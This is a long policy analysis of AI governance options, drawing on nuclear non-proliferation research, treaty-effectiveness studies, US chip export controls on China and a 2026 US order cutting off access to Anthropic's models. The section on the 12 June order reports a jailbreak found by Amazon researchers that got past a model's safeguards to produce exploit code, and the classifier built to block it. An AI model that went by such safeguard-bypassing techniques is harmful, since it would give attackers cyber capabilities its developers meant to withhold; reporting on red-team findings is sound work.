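CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this correction is hard to make for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some members never wanted a bomb, while others wanted one but joined because allies pressed them or because they wanted civilian nuclear technology. Some leaders who wanted a bomb may have inherited a treaty their predecessors had ratified, and leaving it would have revealed their plans. These countries look alike in the data because governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it. Researchers are also unsure when many secret programmes started and stopped. So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result. Of thirteen statistical studies of the treaty, six linked it to less proliferation and seven found mixed results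 or no significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Using data with one observation per country per year, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. According to CSIS, they put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

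Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on factors they could measure, which don't include a leader's private wish for a bomb. Their tests suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, but a smaller one could still make the treaty's effect look larger than it was. The comparison also depends heavily on the treaty's first few decades, because nearly every state has now joined. Their work is good evidence that the treaty reduced proliferation, but weaker evidence of a sixfold reduction.

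### Threats against states that depended on the United States

Economic sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because sanctions succeed mainly when the threat of them keeps a state from starting a programme. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend on American trade and protection, so they drop the idea. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue despite sanctions. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will find two failures and no successes, even though the threat deterred eight governments.

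Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. After that, only inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States pursued nuclear weapons. Miller counts nearly a dozen countries that started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple that have done so since.

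A country that depends on the United States usually also has American protection, and so has less need of a bomb. Dependence could therefore be correlated with restraint even if nobody feared sanctions. The case studies show that protection alone was not enough for South Korea and Taiwan, which both began nuclear programmes while relying on it and stopped under American pressure.

In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), political scientists reviewing Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, mostly accept that sanctions worked, but two of them raise other explanations. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports at about the same time, so the effect of American policy is hard to isolate. Andrew Coe argues that the book neglects the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have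 armed its own friends, so both superpowers gained by working together to hold other states back. A committee that President Johnson set up to review the policy had concluded that the United States could succeed only with Soviet help.

If Coe is right, the superpowers managed to exclude third countries because each included its main rival in the effort. Amodei's coalition of democracies would not have that help from China.

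Coe also uses Miller's evidence against the common fear that each new nuclear power prompts several more. By the mid-1970s, the United States and six other countries had the bomb, but the US government could still stop most others from getting it. One more holdout did not make the effort fail, which supports Suleyman's view that partial containment is worth having, at least for nuclear weapons.

Threats can occasionally stop a programme that is already under way. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* concludes from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan that this requires a government that depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. The government must also believe that the sanctions will end if it complies. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, and perhaps putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with the same country. This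 is hard for the United States to promise. Saunders and colleagues cite President Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a president from the other party.

### Supplier clubs and civilian help

The effect of a supplier club is even harder to measure than that of a treaty. A club tightens its rules for many buyers at once, so researchers have few comparable countries that escaped the change. Other events can also coincide with the new rules. For example, seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and their parts, shortly before the Cold War ended. A country that dropped a missile programme in the early 1990s may have done so because it had lost its suppliers, its enemy or its funding.

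Researchers have had more success studying the opposite policy, sharing technology. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Selection may explain part of this link, because a government that wants a bomb will also look for reactors. Miller disputed the link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He argued that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

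A coalition that shared chips or computing services would likewise make the recipient more capable, but also more dependent and easier to watch. Renting out computing time probably gives the supplier more leverage than selling chips, because the supplier can stop the service at any time.

### Which treaties change behaviour

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues examined the broader question of whether treaties in general achieve their aims. They searched for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries, and found 224. Nautilus reports that the studies with enough detail for a combined analysis covered 53 treaties. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

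Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

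Of the four treaty design features studied, only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to help outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Taken at face value, this is discouraging for AI plans that consist mainly of reports and inspections. But members can't punish a violation they haven't detected, so inspection may be necessary for enforcement even if it achieves little alone.

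Smaller negotiating groups also tended to produce more effective treaties, possibly because a large group weakens the text to satisfy everyone. This seems to favour a small coalition, but the subject of the treaties may explain their success better than the number of negotiators. The successful forums included economic bodies such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization, and countries usually gain from keeping a trade agreement and can retaliate directly against a partner that breaks it.

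Hoffman and colleagues combined results as different as infant deaths and trade volumes by converting each to a score that compares the estimated effect with its margin of error. A tiny effect in a very large sample can therefore score higher than a big effect in a small one. Selection problems in the underlying studies also carry over to the review, and its averages hide exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. Poirier and Hoffman say that there may be too few rigorous studies of many treaties to show a benefit, so the result for security treaties doesn't refute Fuhrmann and Lupu.

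### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

A treaty can also fail because few states join it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the common belief that demanding treaties attract fewer members. They coded the texts of 211 environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006, allowing for how long the agreement had been open. The table shows how each feature changed the number of ratifications with the others held constant.

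| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Precise targets discouraged states from joining treaties, but checks and penalties apparently did not. Giving every member a veto also made no clear difference to whether states joined. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

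They note that they recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, and that many such clauses may be too weak to worry anyone. They also note that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, in which case the dilemma arises during negotiations and is absent from the data.

The figure for developing countries, more than seven times as many ratifications, is too large to take at face value. Negotiators are most likely to offer such help when they want the whole world to join. The sample was also meant to contain only treaties open to every country, but one of the article's examples is a European convention on transporting animals, which few poor countries would have any reason to join. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because assistance mattered most to the poorest countries, as one would expect if the help itself attracted them.

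Spilker and Koubi, two of the same researchers, later got a less encouraging answer from different data. They followed 162 countries' decisions on 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification. So did requiring more than a simple majority in the legislature, as in the United States, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The two studies define a demanding treaty somewhat differently, and together they leave the question open.

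Even if strict terms don't reduce membership, how members behave may depend on which countries they are. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines defence agreements between pairs of countries, on matters such as joint exercises and sharing secrets. Pairs with many partners in common cooperated more under these agreements, which the study attributes to their policies becoming more alike. American allies could probably make an AI agreement work more easily than the United States and China could, but the US government is least worried about its allies' AI.

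### Applying the results to AI

The sanctions research suggests that threats would work best against countries that have not yet begun to develop dangerous AI and that depend on the coalition for chips, trade or defence. China meets neither condition. Assistance appeals most to poor countries, which are not the ones racing to build superintelligence. But it could help bring into the coalition the many countries where a developer of harmful biological tools might operate, which is the danger Adan describes.

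AI changes quickly, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some of the treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied had been collecting ratifications for decades, and a nuclear programme takes years, which gives a threat time to work. But the compute needed to train a given AI model falls by a factor of at least three each year, according to estimates Barnett collected. Poirier and Hoffman's finding that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, before they became legally binding, looks more hopeful. They think that negotiating a treaty may itself change what governments do. But selection would produce the same pattern if governments sign after they have changed their policy.

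A large average effect may also be too small to protect against the worst dangers. Suppose twenty states each independently had the yearly chance of pursuing a bomb that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated. The chance that at least one was pursuing one in a given year would be about 75 percent if all were outside the treaty and 20 percent if all were members. That would be a great improvement for a danger that grows with the number of actors, but if a single uncontrolled AI system could ruin everybody, a 20 percent chance every year would still be far too high.

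These studies all sample governments, which can refuse a treaty, whereas a company has to obey the law where it operates. A national law that applied above a compute threshold would therefore reduce the selection problem, and researchers could compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it. But they would have few companies to compare, and some developers would probably train slightly smaller models to avoid the rule.

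## Denying China advanced AI chips

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the largest attempt so far to deny a state an input to AI, and analysts have better figures on them than anyone had on CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc. But their effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened in those years, because no one can observe what China would have done if it had kept buying chips freely.

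### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but doesn't make them. TSMC in Taiwan prints the designs onto silicon. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of it comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The last step, packaging, joins the processor and memory with thousands of tiny wires.

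Washington can therefore deny China finished chips, or the machines and memory that China needs to make its own, and it does both. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has to print each fine pattern in several passes on older ones, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

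### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell China chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, or equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so didn't need a licence. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped connection speed as a criterion, which brought those chips under the rules. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department began requiring licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The department had also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

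In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, about 120 countries faced caps on the number of chips, and China and others under a US arms embargo could buy none. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that data centre operators could get special licences if they met strict conditions, such as a plan to limit Chinese equipment in their supply chains. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the aim as stopping chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration complained that the rule treated friendly countries as second-tier. It dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody can say how well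 it would have worked.

The US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200. In May 2026 the US government approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reported that the Chinese government had not yet cleared the deals.

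On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies' use of rented chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that these companies had been training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo. The department's statement refers to data centres "in third countries", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places them inside the embargoed countries.

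Exporters now also need licences to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. All five were in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally cancels. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. Alibaba and ByteDance are in those businesses and also train large AI models, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how officials interpret the exemption.

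### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. It finds that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses sales estimates and company accounts, and puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The lower figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points by Epoch's median estimate. Neither figure counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

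Epoch's estimates for 2026 show how far Huawei is behind Nvidia.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of operations per second | 2 | 13.5 |

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, based on the memory it could obtain. About 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, some 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had stockpiled or smugglers had brought in, and the other 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile should run out this year, and with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations reaches a similar result with more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made two million chips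 in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output as a share of Nvidia's would fall from 4 percent to 2 percent.

These comparisons use manufacturers' published speeds, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because its software is less mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Ascend chips are better suited to running finished models. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia for that purpose and has no current plans to train on them. That is half the chips of that type that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

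### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. Epoch then adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each probably sold.

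Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100s, about a third of the AI compute in China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that gets detected could be from 10 to 80 percent.

Other estimates are close, but they are not fully independent of each other. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100s through 2025, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research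 institutions.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Nvidia earns money from a chip whether or not the buyer later sends it to China. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, contradicted him.

Renting compute was generally legal before the November rule, and cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100s. The low figure is about equal to Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, and the high one is more than four times all the AI compute in China. Estimates of China's share of world compute are therefore a poor guide to how much its developers can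 use.

### The gap between the best models

Analysts usually measure China's lag in AI by how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Its index combines many tests and accounts for their difficulty.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The model beat the top American models in a test of web design, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, showed that whether Chinese models have caught up depends heavily on the measure.

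| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, mostly coding and agent tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch's index, from preliminary results | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Trend lines fitted to Epoch's index | 6.1 months |
| Forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 | 8.6 to 8.8 months |

The longer estimates are more convincing as a measure of general ability. Moonshot chose the 35 tests it published, and none covered cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the latest frontier models in those skills. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, but that figure measures performance, and a small difference in test scores can take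 months to close. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. These figures suggest that China is about four to nine months behind, which is well within the range since 2023.

### Did the controls cause the gap?

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, credits export controls on chips with much of America's lead over China in AI. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, argues that China has the energy and talent to compete and "meaningfully lags only on compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they can't buy chips. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

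Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had encouraged China to develop its own chips, though Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling there. Its share of the Chinese market was 66 percent in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect it to fall to about 8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China. Developers who are short of chips also have more reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek became famous for training a strong model on about 2,000 H800s, though Nvidia had designed those chips to get around the first rules. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* makes the same case more generally, but it comes from a market research firm promoting a report and doesn't compare China's progress with what would have happened without the controls.

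The two kinds of control probably have opposite effects on Huawei, because Chinese developers who can't buy American chips have a reason to buy Huawei's and help improve its software, but without foreign machines and memory Huawei can make fewer chips for them. IFP, a Washington think tank, says Beijing would probably create demand for Chinese chips even if American ones were available, and China's reluctance to import the H20 and H200 supports this. But Beijing may be reluctant partly because Washington has cut off supplies before, so the controls could still have strengthened Beijing's support for Chinese chips, even though they did not start it.

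No study has measured how good Chinese models would be now without the controls. The closest estimate is a forecast of compute. According to TrendForce, a report published by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute that year than it could otherwise produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. The report warns against such sales. Its estimate shows that lifting the controls could matter a great deal, but not how many months of progress the extra compute would bring.

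That conversion is difficult because a follower needs less compute than the leader did. The lowest rate Barnett collected has better algorithms cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a developer seven months behind needs about half as much compute as the leader did. At the highest rate, a factor of 60, it needs about an eleventh. The follower first has to learn the better methods, from published research, new employees or distillation. A country can therefore have far less compute and still be only months behind. The shortage may have more effect on how many copies of a model China can run, which matters for an economy or an army but doesn't appear in test scores.

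### What weakens the controls, and what location checks would add

China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, although it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least six times all the AI compute now in China. As Toner argues, keeping a country behind the frontier is easier than keeping it below a fixed level of capability.

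Frequent policy changes also weaken the controls. The US government banned and then allowed the H20 chip within four months, and the November rule leaves the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need closer checks, according to Wang (2026) in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*. A company deciding whether to invest in Chinese chips or wait for American ones has to guess what the US will decide next.

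The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to be able to report their location, perhaps by the signal-timing method that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators have to search for the missing 50,000 through shipping records and interviews. A working location check could quickly show whether the chips were in China, provided nobody had disabled it.

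A location check would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet, and it would do nothing about smuggled memory or chips made in China. For rented computing, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends making cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Together, the two measures could also reduce the need to restrict sales to other countries, such as Malaysia and Brazil, in order to keep chips from China, because officials could see whether the chips had stayed there and who was using them.

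## Restricting who may use a model

Chip controls are meant to keep rivals from building advanced AI. Developers can also refuse people access to models they have already built, because customers use most frontier models over the internet. Companies mostly decided for themselves whom to refuse until June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out all foreigners, including those from allied countries. Two of the world's most capable models then went offline for everyone.

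### Limits that Anthropic chose

Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies kept using its models through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any business more than half owned by companies based in a restricted country, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that such businesses could be forced to share data with intelligence services and could use distillation to build competing models. Anthropic loses customers under the rule, but the rule also hinders its competitors, so security may not be the only motive.

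Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, starts from the opposite default and gives access to Claude Mythos Preview only to those the company picks. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Early on, it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and the company offered up to $100 million of free use.

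This is close to the "adaptation buffer" that Toner recommends, since defenders can start fixing flaws before the capability spreads. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But the company reported that checking and repairing flaws had become the slow part. Attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is repaired, so the count of flaws found overstates how much safer the software had become.

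All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recounts hearing foreign diplomats complain about this in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026). Repairs to American software protect European users too, but a European bank also runs its own code, which no American partner would check. In May the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to ask for access. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reported that US officials had recently blocked wider distribution, so the decision was already not entirely Anthropic's. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries.

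### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

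The letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials acted after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had produced code for exploiting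 one flaw. Every other model the company tried could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Anthropic was judging its own product and wanted it back on sale, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company. If the claim is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them, while some defenders lost a tool they were using. The stated reason, fear of Chinese and Russian spies, also doesn't explain why the order barred the British.

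Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. But later in June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

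### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, US export law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Whether the June order was lawful depends largely on what a user receives when a model answers a question.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might control:

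- The model's weights are the clearest case of technology. However, they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect some of Anthropic's employees and hardly any users.
- A single answer might count if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The letter named no such item.
- Access to the running model is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest basis in law.

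Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the model, because a rival who collects enough of the model's answers can copy much of its ability. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a precedent against this. The rules on deemed exports exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work back from it to the source code. The comparison isn't perfect, because a distiller can automate the questions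 and doesn't need to understand how the original model works.

The order also took an unusual form. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a company immediately and privately, without the usual public consultation. These letters normally concern particular buyers, such as Chinese companies that want chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

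With this letter, the government used the kind of blocking power that Amodei had proposed days earlier, but without the independent testing or the protection against political favouritism that he wanted. An improvised order is easier than a law to challenge in court and to turn against a disfavoured company, so anyone who wants governments to keep people from using dangerous models has a reason to want a law first.

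### What changed before the controls ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and institutions, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | General public again | The same US organisations, with talks about others |
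| September | General public, with a newer version, 5.1 | Vetted partners, now including the EU's cybersecurity agency |

"General public" still left out the countries and companies that Anthropic itself refuses to serve.

Before the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming work. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick set three conditions: Anthropic had to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use. He kept the right to reimpose the controls.

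Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing capacity for government testing. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. If the Amazon technique was as minor as Anthropic maintains, the classifier made little difference to security, and the lasting change was the government's greater influence over releases.

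The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not get version 5.1, which Anthropic had just released. In October, Anthropic replaced the single list of Glasswing members with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

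### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, 2026) cites diplomats who said that delegates were discussing an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. An exempted country could decide which of its banks and hospitals needed the model, whereas Washington keeps that decision if it exempts companies one at a time, as it did on 26 June.

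Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the meeting that sharing was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. French president Emmanuel Macron expected wider access within weeks. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The leaders agreed to share evaluations of AI models and work towards common methods.

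Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, made a request similar to Ryan's and Adan's arguments for inclusion. He told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that partners should help shape the controls, so that everyone applies similar standards instead of having them imposed. Britain wanted access to the models, while the UAE also wanted a say in the rules, and a government could easily get access without getting a say.

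The episode weakens one argument for exclusion. The nuclear-style club that Emery-Xu and colleagues favour probably depends on outsiders having remote access to models. After June, a government considering that arrangement would have to ask what happens if the supplier's government changes its mind about allowing access.

### Plans for home-grown AI

European politicians drew that conclusion quickly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cutoff a "wake-up call". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counters that the models were unavailable in the United States too. It argues that the government probably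 used export law because no other tool was available, and did not intend to cut Europe off. But a European hospital that depends on a model loses access to it whatever the government's motive.

Kerry compares the order with the Snowden affair. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked details of American internet surveillance. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry believes the June order similarly treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to treat the United States the same way.

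The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Kerry draws. The distrust after 2013 had lasting legal effects but did not reduce Europe's dependence. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud computing market, found that European providers' share of their own market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed at about that level. However, the services kept working after Snowden revealed the spying, whereas in June the service stopped, which is harder for a power company or a bank to overlook.

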